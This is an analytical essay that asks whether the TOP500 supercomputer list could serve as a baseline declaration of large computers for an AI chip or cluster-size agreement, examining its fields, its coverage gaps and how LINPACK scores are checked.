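# The TOP500 list as a register of large computing systems, and its gaps

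## The TOP500 list and what a baseline declaration is for

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest computers among those whose owners or manufacturers submit the result of a standard speed test. Its compilers have published a new edition twice a year since 1993, and it is free to read. Each entry lists the machine, the institution that runs it, the country, and the machine's speed and main components. Public laboratories and research centres own most of the machines near the top, though the Italian oil company Eni has two in the first ten and Microsoft has one.

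The compilers built the list to describe a market, but it might also help governments that wanted to limit AI chips or the size of the clusters that hold them. Those governments would have to start from a record of the large computers that already exist, including those that forecast the weather or simulate nuclear weapons. Such a record is called a baseline declaration. The parties to an agreement file it at the outset, and inspectors compare later changes with it. The TOP500 is the closest existing record to a baseline for scientific machines, meaning large computers that do mainly research or engineering computation, whoever owns them. The inventory of AI clusters, which their owners build mainly to train or run AI models, would have to come largely from other sources.

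### A market survey from Mannheim

Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim began publishing counts of supercomputers in 1986, at a yearly seminar in the city. The numbers came mainly from the manufacturers. Meuer recalled in *The Mannheim Supercomputer Statistics 1986-1992* that he could check them in Europe and, except at classified sites, in the United States, but had "no real chance" of doing so in Japan.

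Counting supercomputers worked as long as people agreed on what one was. In the mid-1980s the word meant a vector machine, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, from one of a handful of firms such as Cray or Fujitsu. By the end of the decade, small, cheap vector machines were also on sale, as were massively parallel machines, which split a problem among many processors. A count of them all was no longer a useful measure of the market. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes two years of experiments with other measures, after which Meuer and Erich Strohmaier settled on a fixed-length list ordered by measured speed. They chose 500 because earlier studies suggested that they could find at least that many qualifying systems. They insisted on measurement because the estimates in circulation were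 often "outlandish", and some referred to machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. They chose the LINPACK test, which times the solution of a large system of linear equations, because it had by far the most published results. The main alternative would have let them rank no more than 40 percent of the machines.

The first list appeared in June 1993. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the top machine was at Los Alamos National Laboratory and performed 59.7 billion operations a second. In TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the organisers describe that list as a one-time exercise for a small conference. They made a second list for an American conference later that year and continued after seeing how much they could learn from comparing the two. TOP500 names four present compilers: Strohmaier, Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, Horst Simon of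 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Martin Meuer of Prometeus, the German company that operates the list. Hans Meuer was also a compiler until his death in 2014.

The TOP500's stated purpose has stayed close to the original one. Its *Introduction and Objectives* says that manufacturers and users want to know how many large systems there are, where they are and what they do, and that such statistics help people understand the market. It adds that "errors are bound to exist" and asks readers to report them. This is reasonable for market statistics, since a few wrong or missing entries hardly change a trend across 500 machines.

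The 68th edition came out on 16 November 2026. Its machines have a combined speed of 19.57 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and a petaflop/s is a thousandth of that). The machine in 500th place runs at 2.857 petaflop/s, which is the threshold for entering the list. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the total has risen 4.4 percent since June and the threshold 7.3 percent. The top ten did not change. Only 27 systems are new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". The organisers connect this with the flow of new hardware to AI data centres. Strohmaier and colleagues counted an average of about 190 new systems per edition until about 2012. At 27 per edition, replacing the whole list would take some nine years (own arithmetic).

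Speed and systems are both unevenly distributed in the edition, which matters to anyone using it as an inventory. The ten fastest machines together reach 9.86 exaflop/s, half of the total for all 500 (own arithmetic). The United States has 163 systems and China 18, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), but the fastest machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, is Chinese. LineShine had not appeared in any edition before June 2026.

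### What the speeds measure

Scientific computers do most of their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation in which some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent that sets the scale. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation. More bits make a number more precise. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits, while the common 16-bit formats keep two or three.

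Much simulation needs the long format. A climate model calculates many time steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can accumulate. Training a neural network consists of a vast number of small, noisy adjustments, so a little extra rounding rarely spoils the outcome. AI developers therefore work mostly in low-precision arithmetic, on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Short numbers use less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process far more of them per second. A machine's AI throughput is its peak speed in this kind of arithmetic.

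Most of that throughput comes from accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many operations in parallel, alongside or in place of a general-purpose processor. In November 2026, 291 of the 500 listed machines had them, up from 276 in June, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). An accelerator's speed depends on the number format. For example, Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, has over 4,000 AMD accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflop/s in FP64 and 20 exaflop/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, which is 63 times as fast on the same hardware (own arithmetic).

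The TOP500 ranks machines by FP64 speed alone, and each entry gives two figures for it. Rmax is the speed the machine reached in the test. The current version of the test, High Performance LINPACK (HPL), has the computer solve *n* equations in *n* unknowns. The rules in TOP500 (2026) fix the solution method, which takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations. Rmax is this number, rather than a count made during the run, divided by the running time. A machine that solves 20 million equations has performed about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, so if it took 89 minutes, its Rmax is one exaflop/s (own arithmetic). The table of coefficients alone would fill 3.2 petabytes of memory, which is one reason a small computer cannot achieve a high score.

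Rpeak is the theoretical maximum speed of the same hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of cores, the clock speed and the operations each core completes per cycle. The organisers publish an Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s for LineShine, which has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles a second. These figures imply 128 FP64 operations per core per cycle (own arithmetic). LineShine's Rmax is 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of its Rpeak. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* defines the peak as the speed "that the vendor is guaranteed never to exceed". The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood warns that Rpeak is poorly defined, because it depends on how the person who runs the benchmark interprets the theoretical maximum.

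People easily confuse a machine's HPL result with its peak performance. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) lists Lux at 220.79 petaflop/s, while Tom's Hardware lists it at 317. The lower number is the HPL result, and the higher one is almost certainly the peak. An inventory that took its figures from press reports would be off by about 40 percent for this machine.

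Neither figure measures AI throughput. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, comes closer because the machine solves a similar problem mostly in low precision, then refines the answer to FP64 accuracy. On HPL, LineShine beats El Capitan, the American machine in second place, by 2.198 exaflop/s to 1.809. On HPL-MxP, TOP500 reports 16.7 exaflop/s for El Capitan and 7.92 for LineShine. The order reverses because El Capitan has accelerators with fast low-precision circuits, while LineShine has only general-purpose processors.

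### What a baseline declaration does

Arms control agreements limit things that already exist in some quantity, so they usually begin with a declaration in which each party states how many it has and where. If inspectors find 400 missiles at a base, they need that declaration to tell whether the number is a violation.

The clearest model for a baseline declaration is in nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the agency's standard agreement of 1972, INFCIRC/153, a state must send an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The report must describe the material as it stood on the last day of that month. The agency uses it to build a single inventory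 for the country. The state then reports changes month by month, and inspectors visit to verify both the initial report and the changes since.

An initial report can be useful even when it is false, as North Korea's was. North Korea filed its report in 1992, declaring that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples from the site pointed to several occasions over a longer period. The report turned what would otherwise have been some odd laboratory results into a contradiction that the government had to explain. Its refusal to admit inspectors to two further sites became an international dispute within months.

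The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the case of computers because it also covers legal equipment. Each government must declare within 30 days whether it has any chemical weapons and, if so, give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must also declare parts of its civilian chemical industry. A plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War that is now used to make plastics, must be declared with its name, operator and address. The plant is listed because its owner could turn it to forbidden work, not because anyone accuses it of doing so, and the declaration gives inspectors a baseline to compare with what they find.

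### Why scientific machines come into a limit on AI

A supercomputer for climate research is in much the same position as the phosgene plant. The drafters of an agreement on AI chips or cluster size would have no objection to it, but they could not leave it out of the agreement.

One reason is that governments would want exemptions. A rule against clusters above a certain number of accelerators would catch many national research machines, and governments are unlikely to give up the computers they use to forecast the weather and maintain nuclear warheads. An exemption for named machines, each with a stated capacity and purpose, is much harder to abuse than one for "scientific computing" in general, which the owner of any AI cluster could claim by describing its work as research. Nuclear safeguards follow a similar principle, in that a state can exempt small amounts of material, up to a fixed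 total, only by asking the IAEA.

If the agreement capped each country's total computing capacity, scientific machines would have to be included in the total, or at least listed separately beside it. A few large machines would make up most of the total, because ten of them account for half the combined speed of the TOP500. Leaving out one machine of LineShine's size would distort the total more than errors in a hundred small ones.

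Converting a chemical plant to weapons production also takes time and changes to pipes and valves, whereas an operator can switch a machine with modern accelerators from simulating turbulence to training a language model by submitting a different job. Lux does both kinds of work by design. According to The Vanguard USA, it combines traditional modelling with AI training and inference, and about half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node running for one hour) go to a government programme for AI in science, while the other half are available to AMD, which makes its chips. Whether Lux is a scientific machine or an AI cluster is already a matter of judgement. A baseline declaration wouldn't settle that, but it would record how the owner described the machine, so that a later change in its use could be identified by comparison.

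The three purposes call for different information. An exemption mainly requires knowing exactly which machine is meant and what it does. A total depends critically on coverage and the unit of measurement. Conversion cannot be detected without recent data and some form of access.

### Seven tests

From these purposes and from treaty practice one can derive seven tests for any inventory of large computers, whoever compiled it.

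The meaning of a gap in a register depends on whether reporting is mandatory. A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare whether it holds chemical weapons, even if it has none, and a false declaration breaches the treaty. Where nobody has to report a computer, its absence from a register may mean that it does not exist, but it may equally mean that the owner did not think the benchmark was worth running or preferred to keep the machine secret.

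*Completeness* is the share of the machines within an agreed scope that the register contains. The scope, including the threshold, has to be set first. Any threshold leaves out the machines below it and gives owners an incentive to split a large cluster into several that each stay under it. Completeness is also the hardest property to establish from the register alone, because evidence of a missing machine has to come from elsewhere, such as purchase records, electricity use or satellite images.

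The IAEA rightly treats *correctness* as separate from completeness, since every line of an inventory can be true while half the lines are missing. Errors in both directions harm a baseline. A government has an obvious reason to declare too little, but it can also gain by declaring too much. Inflated figures are only a nuisance in a ranking, but in a baseline they give a government room to cheat. If it declares 10,000 accelerators and owns 7,000, it can add 3,000 later without any visible departure from its declaration.

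A *relevant unit* is one that tracks the thing the agreement is meant to limit. Nuclear safeguards use the "effective kilogram", which weights uranium enriched to 1 percent or more by the square of its enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 90 percent count as 81 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 4 percent counts as 0.16 (own arithmetic). Computing has no agreed equivalent. If the drafters counted accelerators, LineShine would score zero, although it came fourth on HPL-MxP. If they counted FP64 speed, it would outrank machines that are better suited to AI. Arithmetic can sometimes correct for a poor unit if the entry names the hardware.

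*Identity and location* have to be exact enough for an inspector to find the machine and know that it is the right one. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons from 2011 to 2026, relied on a unique identifier for every missile and heavy bomber. Computers are awkward to identify because owners extend them in place, divide them into partitions and reuse names. Without a lasting identifier, an inspector would have difficulty telling an upgraded machine from a second one in the next hall.

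*Timeliness* requires a common date for the opening inventory and a schedule for updates. New START combined a full exchange of data every six months with notices of individual changes within days. Six months is a long time for computers, because a well-supplied operator could presumably install a system the size of Lux, a little over 500 nodes, or move it elsewhere between one half-yearly report and the next.

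The last test is the *means of checking*: who may verify an entry, with what access, and what happens if the owner refuses. Meuer had this problem with the Japanese figures in the 1980s, when only the quality of a market survey was at stake. Treaty inspectors can count chips in a hall much as they count missiles, but past use is harder to verify. Reprocessing plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can date, whereas a computer that trained a language model last month looks the same today as one that ran climate simulations. To verify use, inspectors would need the machine's logs or monitoring equipment that was already in place.

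## How a machine gets onto the list and what its entry records

A machine enters the TOP500 when somebody submits it. The operator usually runs the LINPACK benchmark and sends in the result through the list's website, according to Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers, in the South China Morning Post's 2022 article *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. Manufacturers also submit machines. TOP500's call for participation does not limit who may submit one, and a submitter needs only an account.

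Running the benchmark is rarely the obstacle to getting listed. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* reports that many centres that stay off the list still run the benchmark while testing a new machine. It names the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois as boycotting the list. NCSA's boycott is incomplete, since its DeltaAI machine was 119th in June 2026, according to TOP500. An institution with one machine on the list may therefore not have submitted all its machines.

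### Deadlines and terms

For the November 2026 edition, submitters had to register a new machine by 24 October, and install it and send any better LINPACK result by 1 November. The deadlines for the June edition, dated 22 June, were 5 and 12 June. These dates give an edition something like the common reporting date that a baseline declaration needs, but only for new machines and new results. The call contains no request for owners to confirm their existing entries, so an edition combines recent reports on new machines with older reports on the rest.

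The form has lines for the manufacturer, the model, the customer's full name, the location, the year of installation or last major update, the field of application, the number and type of processors, and the main memory, but no separate line for accelerators. Submitters send the LINPACK figure to Dongarra. Anyone who finds a mistake after the deadline has to contact the organisers directly, according to TOP500's *Submit Results*. Judging by R&D World's 2015 *call for participation in the 46th top500 list*, all this has hardly changed in a decade.

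Submitters agree that their information is correct, complete and accurate "to the best of your knowledge". Someone who submits a wrong figure in good faith therefore doesn't breach the terms, and the terms set no penalty for someone who does it knowingly. The organisers may include or leave out a machine at their discretion and may remove an entry without notice or a reason, and neither decision is open to judicial review. In TOP500's legal notice, Prometeus, the company that operates the list, disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of what others submit.

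These terms are sensible for a free ranking, but a treaty secretariat couldn't work under them, because a state would want to know why its own declared machine, or a rival's, had disappeared from the register. They also mean that a machine may be missing from the list because the organisers turned it down.

### Machines that the rules keep out

The organisers accept only general-purpose systems, which they define as computers that can solve a range of scientific problems. A computer built to run only one kind of simulation does not qualify, however fast it is. They also expect a system to be persistent, meaning available for use over an extended period, and they exclude any system that its owner designed or assembled mainly to rank highly.

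The persistence rule stops a company from renting a large number of chips for a weekend and listing them as a supercomputer. It would also exclude a cluster assembled for two months to train one AI model and then split up, even though a limit on cluster size would need to cover such a cluster.

Because the list is supposed to describe a market, another rule limits the combined speed of machines at a vendor's own sites to 5 percent of that vendor's total installed performance. The organisers may not apply this cap as written. The June 2026 TOP500 table lists Nvidia as both manufacturer and owner of Eos, Selene and TAIPEI-1, which together reach 207 petaflop/s. All the machines in the first 124 places with Nvidia as manufacturer reach about 800 petaflop/s, so the company's own three make up about a quarter of that. Even if Nvidia had made all 376 remaining machines, those three would still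 account for more than 6 percent of its total (own arithmetic). Perhaps the organisers also count machines that other firms build around Nvidia's chips, or machines that are not on the list.

Whatever the method, the cap removes working machines from the list when it applies. The firms that own these machines have the easiest access to new accelerators, so a baseline declaration would require a complete count from vendors.

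### One record, field by field

The compilers also publish each edition as a data file with one record per machine. The table shows most of the fields in the June 2026 records for LineShine and for Eagle, Microsoft's machine in seventh place (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026).

| Field | LineShine | Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| System ID | 180490 | 180236 |
| Hardware | LingKun, LX2 304C 1.55GHz, LingQi | Microsoft NDv5, Xeon Platinum 8480C, NVIDIA H100, Infiniband NDR |
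| Site | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | Microsoft Azure |
| Site address | blank | a web link |
| Town, country | ShenZhen, China | "None", United States |
| Year | 2025 | 2023 |
| Area of installation | Research | Industry |
| Cores | 13,789,440 | 2,073,600 |
| Rmax (petaflop/s) | 2,198.4 | 561.2 |
| Rpeak (petaflop/s) | 2,735.8 | 846.8 |
| Nmax | 37,647,359 | 11,796,480 |
| N-half | 29,880,729 | 0 |
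| Power (kW) | 42,220 | blank |

*Location* is the weakest part. No machine near the top, including LineShine, has a street address, because the address fields are either blank or contain links to websites. Eagle's entry gives only its country, the United States. The town is also blank for Eni's two machines, HPC6 and HPC7, although TOP500's commentary on the same edition places HPC6 in Ferrera Erbognone. Some entries don't name the owner. The machine in 89th place is listed as belonging to a "Research Institute" in Japan, and TOP500 (2024) listed a "Service Provider T" in China and a "Software Company MCA" in Canada in its November edition. The form asks for the customer's full name, so the organisers evidently make exceptions.

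The *year* is the year of installation or of the last major update, and a reader cannot tell which. LUMI, in Finland, is listed with the year 2023, although it was already third in the June edition of TOP500 (2022). Frontier, at Oak Ridge, is still listed with 2021, although its owner has improved its score more than once since.

The file labels the next field "number of processors", but it counts *cores*, the units inside a chip that carry out instructions. The counting method can change. TOP500 (2023) gave Eagle 1,123,200 cores in November 2023. The current figure is 85 percent higher (own arithmetic), but Rmax and Rpeak are the same. Extra chips would have raised the theoretical peak, so the new figure is almost certainly a recount of the same hardware.

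The *hardware* description is free text, and it can omit the most important component. The entry for the 39th-ranked machine, at the South Korean company Kakao, names only an Intel processor with a clock speed of 2.7 GHz. The machine has 36,720 cores and an Rpeak of 78.65 petaflop/s, so each core would have to complete 793 FP64 operations per cycle, six times as many as LineShine's (own arithmetic). The machine must have accelerators that the entry leaves out. Anyone who searched the file for accelerator names to find AI-capable machines would miss it.

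*Nmax* is the number of equations in the run that produced Rmax. It also gives a minimum for the machine's memory, which has to hold a table of Nmax × Nmax numbers of eight bytes each. For LineShine that minimum is 11.3 petabytes (own arithmetic). This is useful because the file has no memory field. The form does have one, and TOP500 uses memory size to rank identical computers, so the organisers presumably have more information than they publish.

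*N-half* should record the problem size at which the machine reaches half of Rmax. It is zero in the 18 records after LineShine's. Somebody seems to have used a formula to fill in LineShine's own value, 29,880,729, which matches its Nmax divided by the cube root of two to the last digit (own arithmetic). The work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so a problem of this size needs half as much arithmetic as one of size Nmax, and a machine would not normally drop to half speed there.

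*Power* is blank for 50 of the first 100 machines in the June 2026 table, and for 64 of the first 124 (own count). Nine of the top ten have a figure, so the gap is easy to miss at the top of the list. Further down, figures are missing most consistently for commercial owners. All four of Microsoft's machines in those 124 places lack one, as do all three of SoftBank's and all three of the cloud company Core42's. Power figures would be most useful for these owners' machines, because inspectors could compare the figures with a building's electricity supply. The power can sometimes be worked out even when the field is blank. TOP500's June energy-efficiency ranking gives no power figure for the German machine Otus, but it does give the machine's efficiency, which implies about 68 kilowatts (own arithmetic).

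The file lacks several things that a declaration would need. It has no chip count, no serial numbers and no date for the benchmark run, and its only indication of what a machine does is a one-word sector label such as "Research" or "Industry". The system ID identifies an entry in the organisers' database, and an inspector would not find it on the hardware.

Rao and Chien (2025) ran into these gaps in *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* when they tried to estimate the emissions of all 500 machines on the November 2024 list. The list lacked GPU counts for 209 machines and memory capacity for 499. They could work from the processor cores for machines without accelerators, but the list had too little information about the accelerators in many of the others. Searching other public sources reduced the missing GPU counts to 86 and the missing memory figures to 292. Utilisation, the share of time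 a machine is busy, was missing for all 500 machines before the search and 497 after it. The information owners publish can therefore fill in much of the missing hardware data, but almost none of the data on use.

Rao and Chien call the basic structural data "high quality" because an entry requires it. That is fair for the processor model or the total number of cores, with exceptions like Kakao's, but the required fields are mostly those needed for ranking.

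The organisers also edit records after release. The June 2026 data file lists the machine in 20th place as "NIPA()-CL1". A later copy of the table lists it as "NIPA(NHN Cloud)-CL-1", with a faster type of network. These look like ordinary corrections, but neither copy marks the change, so anyone using an edition as evidence should keep a dated copy.

### Upgrades, partitions and old scores

When an owner enlarges a machine, the list usually keeps the entry's name and updates its figures. LUMI went from 151.9 petaflop/s in June 2022 to 379.7 today. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, entered in November 2023 with 585 petaflop/s on 4.7 million cores and now has 1,012 on 9.3 million. A government that used Aurora's first entry as its baseline would have recorded about half of the machine.

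A machine's score can rise without added hardware. Frontier went from 1,102 to 1,194 petaflop/s between June 2022 and November 2023, while its core count fell slightly. The operators had presumably tuned the software or the settings. El Capitan is a mixed case. TOP500 (2025) listed it in June 2025 with 1,742 petaflop/s on 11,039,616 cores, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives a new measurement of 1,809 petaflop/s on 11,340,000 cores. That is 2.7 percent more cores and 3.8 percent more speed (own arithmetic).

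Rpeak, which ought to depend on the hardware alone, is no steadier. Frontier's Rpeak has risen 22 percent since November 2023, while its core count has risen only 4 percent (own arithmetic). Most of the rise must therefore come from a different assumption about clock speed or operations per cycle. An inspector who used either speed to detect growth would get false alarms. A count of chips would avoid them, but the file doesn't include one.

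TOP500's commentary can also mix old and new figures for the same machine. The June 2026 commentary gives El Capitan's new score in the main table, but its old score and old core count in the table for the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP. The June 2025 commentary lists Frontier with 8,699,904 cores, the 2023 figure, next to its newer score of 1.353 exaflop/s. Someone copying from the commentary could easily pair a score with the wrong hardware.

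Many machines consist of partitions, sections with different hardware, and owners often enter these separately. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has one entry for its accelerated part, at 175.3 petaflop/s, and another for its general-purpose part, at 40.1. Shaheen III in Saudi Arabia is also split in two. Separate entries are helpful for an agreement on AI because they separate the accelerators from the ordinary processors, but they make counting harder. Samsung has an entry called SSC-24 in 25th place and an "SSC-24 Energy Module", with the same model of server, processor and accelerator, in 363rd. The second may be a separate machine, or it may equally be a small section of the first that Samsung measured separately for the energy-efficiency ranking, in which case the list counts those chips twice.

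Identical entries cause a similar problem. The Korean weather service has two machines, Guru and Maru, with the same number of cores, the same score and the same power consumption. Sunrise and Zenith, both in Cambridge, also match in cores and speed but are listed under slightly different owners. Each pair may well be two real machines that share one measurement. According to TOP500's published method, the compilers have sometimes filled in missing data by interpolating between two measured systems or using the score of the next smaller one. That wording probably dates from the list's early years, but no field shows which scores, if any, still come from such estimates.

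No one has to measure a machine again after it is listed, so its score can stay on the list for as long as it is high enough. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, led the list in 2016 with 93 petaflop/s and was 27th in June 2026 with the same score. Frontier TDS, a smaller machine with the same hardware as Frontier, has been listed at 19.20 petaflop/s since June 2022. These scores may still be accurate if the hardware has not changed, but they are not evidence that either machine is still complete or still in use.

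### How machines leave

The organisers can remove a machine because its owner has shut it down, but only if they find out. Their call for participation asks for news of "entries that are no longer valid" but doesn't require anyone to send it. A dismantled machine can therefore remain in the ranking for years, and a baseline that included it would overstate how much computing capacity the owner has.

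Being overtaken by faster machines is probably the more common way to leave the list. According to TOP500, the entry threshold in June 2026 was 2.66 petaflop/s, and the machine in last place had ranked 476th six months earlier. The 24 machines that had ranked below it dropped off the list unless their owners had upgraded them.

In November 2024 the machine in 401st place had 2.69 petaflop/s, so it and the 99 machines below it were under today's threshold of 2.857. Unless their owners have upgraded them, a fifth of that edition has dropped off the list in two years, whether or not the machines still run (own arithmetic). Among them are Banting, a Canadian government computer with 2.68 petaflop/s, and Hypercluster, a Microsoft Research machine with Nvidia accelerators and 2.67 petaflop/s.

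Recent machines can also fall off the list. KAIROS, in Toulouse, was the most energy-efficient supercomputer in the world in June 2026, one edition after it entered the rankings. It has modern Nvidia chips that are well suited to AI, and its performance is 3.046 petaflop/s. Another rise as large as the last one would bring the entry threshold to 3.066 petaflop/s (own arithmetic) and push KAIROS off after less than two years on the list.

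Scrapped machines and outranked ones disappear from the list in the same way, so anyone compiling an inventory has to go back through earlier editions and collect every machine above the size that the agreement covers. Entries have to be matched by site, name and hardware, because a machine keeps its name after an upgrade and a correction to an entry may change the name. For each machine that has dropped out, its last entry gives the owner and the last known configuration. Somebody then has to ask the owner what happened to it, or look for a notice of its retirement.

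## Checking whether a submitted LINPACK result is true

The TOP500's submission form does not screen out invented scores. The figures in a LINPACK result have to be consistent with each other, which gives some protection, and the organisers make a few checks of their own. Nearly all of these safeguards are against inflated scores, but an arms-control inspector would usually be more worried about understated ones.

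### How HPL produces a score

HPL starts by filling a matrix of coefficients, *A*, with random numbers. The matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns, and a further column, *b*, holds the right-hand sides of the equations. The computer has to find the *n* unknowns, *x*, for which *Ax* = *b*.

The computer uses the method that schools teach for solving two or three equations. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to eliminate the first unknown, then does the same with the second equation and the second unknown, and so on until the last equation has only one unknown left. The multipliers form a triangular table *L*, and what remains of the equations forms another, *U*. Multiplying the two gives the original matrix with its rows reordered, hence the name LU decomposition. The rows are reordered because the computer uses partial pivoting. Before each step, it looks down the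 current column for the largest number and moves that row to the top. This avoids dividing by a very small number, which would magnify rounding errors. Finally, the computer solves the last equation, puts the answer into the one above it, and works back up.

The official count of about (2/3)*n*³ operations follows from the method. After *k* steps, *n* − *k* equations remain, each with *n* − *k* coefficients. The computer updates each coefficient with one multiplication and one subtraction, so step *k* takes 2(*n* − *k*)² operations. Adding these up over all the steps gives the official count. Working back up through the equations to find the unknowns takes only about *n*² more operations.

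A large machine has to share this work among thousands of processors. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* explains that the program cuts the matrix into blocks and distributes them across a grid of processes. Whenever one column of the grid finishes its part of the elimination, it sends the result to the others, which need it to continue. A high score therefore requires a good network as well as fast chips. Strohmaier and colleagues note that the benchmark lowered the rankings of loosely connected machines. This is valuable for an agreement on cluster size, because a hall of unconnected chips could not produce a score like LineShine's.

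The program times only the solver. It then generates *A* and *b* again, because the elimination has overwritten them, and calculates a scaled residual:

*r* = ‖*Ax* − *b*‖∞ / [ε (‖*A*‖∞ ‖*x*‖∞ + ‖*b*‖∞) *n*]

The numerator is the largest error in any equation when the computed *x* is put back in, and the denominator is roughly the error expected from rounding alone. The symbol ‖ ‖∞ means the largest absolute value in a column of numbers, or the largest row total of absolute values in a matrix. The constant ε is the relative rounding error of FP64, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. With the usual setting, a run passes if *r* is below 16.

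SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, written for a student supercomputing contest, includes a sample output with a problem size *n* of 102,144, a time of 514.92 seconds, a residual of 0.002 and a speed of 1,380 billion operations a second. Dividing (2/3)*n*³ by the time gives the same speed (own arithmetic).

The test problem itself has been faulty. Dongarra and Julien Langou showed in *The Problem with the Linpack Benchmark Matrix Generator* (2008) that the old random-number generator produced matrices with identical columns at certain sizes. Around *n* = 1.3 million, this happened at every multiple of 2,048. Such matrices give equations with no unique solution, and some machines had been tested on them for years. A new version of HPL replaced the generator and the correctness test in the same year. The flaw probably had little effect on the ranking, because the elimination takes about as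 long either way.

### Why the rules fix the method

Submitters can choose *n* and tune the software for their machine. They can also replace the elimination and solving routines completely, according to R&D World's *TOP500 Answers the Most Frequently Asked Questions about the Project* (2015), a reprint of the organisers' answers. But they have to use the prescribed matrix and reach the prescribed accuracy.

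The remaining restrictions exist because the official operation count comes from a formula, so a method that needed fewer operations would get credit for operations it did not perform. The rules therefore exclude methods such as Strassen's, which multiplies two matrices by splitting each into four blocks and using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. If HPL could do all its work this way, one round of splitting would raise the score by up to 14 percent and three rounds by up to 49 percent, ignoring the extra additions (own arithmetic). The rules also require partial pivoting, because a machine that skipped the search and the row swaps would save time but lose accuracy.

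The rules also forbid emulating FP64 with integer arithmetic, and solving the equations in lower precision and then refining the answer. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, measures performance with the second method. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is about nine times its HPL score, so submitters have a considerable incentive to break the rule against lower precision.

The residual check can catch some runs that skip pivoting, but it cannot detect violations of the other bans. It measures only the accuracy of the answer, and an answer computed partly in low precision and then refined can be as accurate as one computed in FP64 throughout. An owner could therefore use low precision, pass the test and report a higher speed. To detect this, somebody would have to inspect the software or watch the run.

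The theoretical peak puts only a loose upper limit on such cheating. In the June 2026 data file from Meuer and colleagues, Rmax ranges from 45 to 82 percent of Rpeak for the first 19 machines (own arithmetic), so a machine that reached 50 percent could claim 75 without standing out. Comparing machines with the same chip narrows the range in some cases. The four in this group with Nvidia's GH200 chip all fall between 75 and 82 percent, although the three with the H200 range from 45 to 80. No other machine near the top of the list uses LineShine's processor, so this comparison can't be made for LineShine, the entry where it would matter most.

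### The arithmetic for LineShine

Solving LineShine's 37,647,359 equations takes 3.557 × 10^22 operations by the official formula. At 2.1984 exaflop/s, that would take 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours (own arithmetic), which matches the run time Lockwood gives.

The agreement is weak evidence because Lockwood does not give a source for the time. He or somebody else may have calculated it from *n* and Rmax, in which case it had to match. A time from the original output file would be better evidence, though it would still be only text that the submitter supplied.

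The memory check compares the 11.3 petabytes that the matrix needs with separate information about the hardware. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists 22,680 nodes, each with 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, or about 13 petabytes in total. The matrix would fill some 87 percent of that (own arithmetic). Strohmaier and colleagues say that HPL runs best on problems that use all of a machine's memory, so one would expect a serious attempt at a high score to use most of it.

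The entry's core count and power figure also agree with the hardware description. Each node has 608 cores, so 22,680 nodes have 13,789,440, the number in the list. Dongarra gives the power of one processor as 690 watts, so all 45,360 would draw 31.3 megawatts. The entry's total is 42.2 megawatts, which leaves a plausible 11 megawatts for memory, network and everything else (own arithmetic).

The table applies the same calculation to other machines, using the June 2026 data file. Every figure except *n* is own arithmetic.

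| Machine | *n* | Operations | Implied run time (minutes) | Matrix (petabytes) | Rmax / Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 37,647,359 | 3.56 × 10^22 | 270 | 11.3 | 80% |
| El Capitan | 24,768,000 | 1.01 × 10^22 | 93 | 4.9 | 64% |
| Aurora | 28,773,888 | 1.59 × 10^22 | 262 | 6.6 | 51% |
| Fugaku | 21,288,960 | 6.43 × 10^21 | 243 | 3.6 | 82% |
| Eagle | 11,796,480 | 1.09 × 10^21 | 33 | 1.1 | 66% |
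| MareNostrum 5 (accelerated) | 6,194,944 | 1.58 × 10^20 | 15 | 0.3 | 70% |

None of these values is absurd, so the check finds no typing errors or impossible claims here. But a competent fabricator could pass it with an invented machine by choosing a node count, working out the memory and the peak, picking an *n* that fills most of the memory, setting the score at 75 percent of the peak and calculating the time. The fabricator could also make up the residual, a small number that nobody outside can recompute. The output file is plain text, and even a genuine one relies on a clock on the submitter's own machine and on software the submitter controls, since submitters may replace most of the program.

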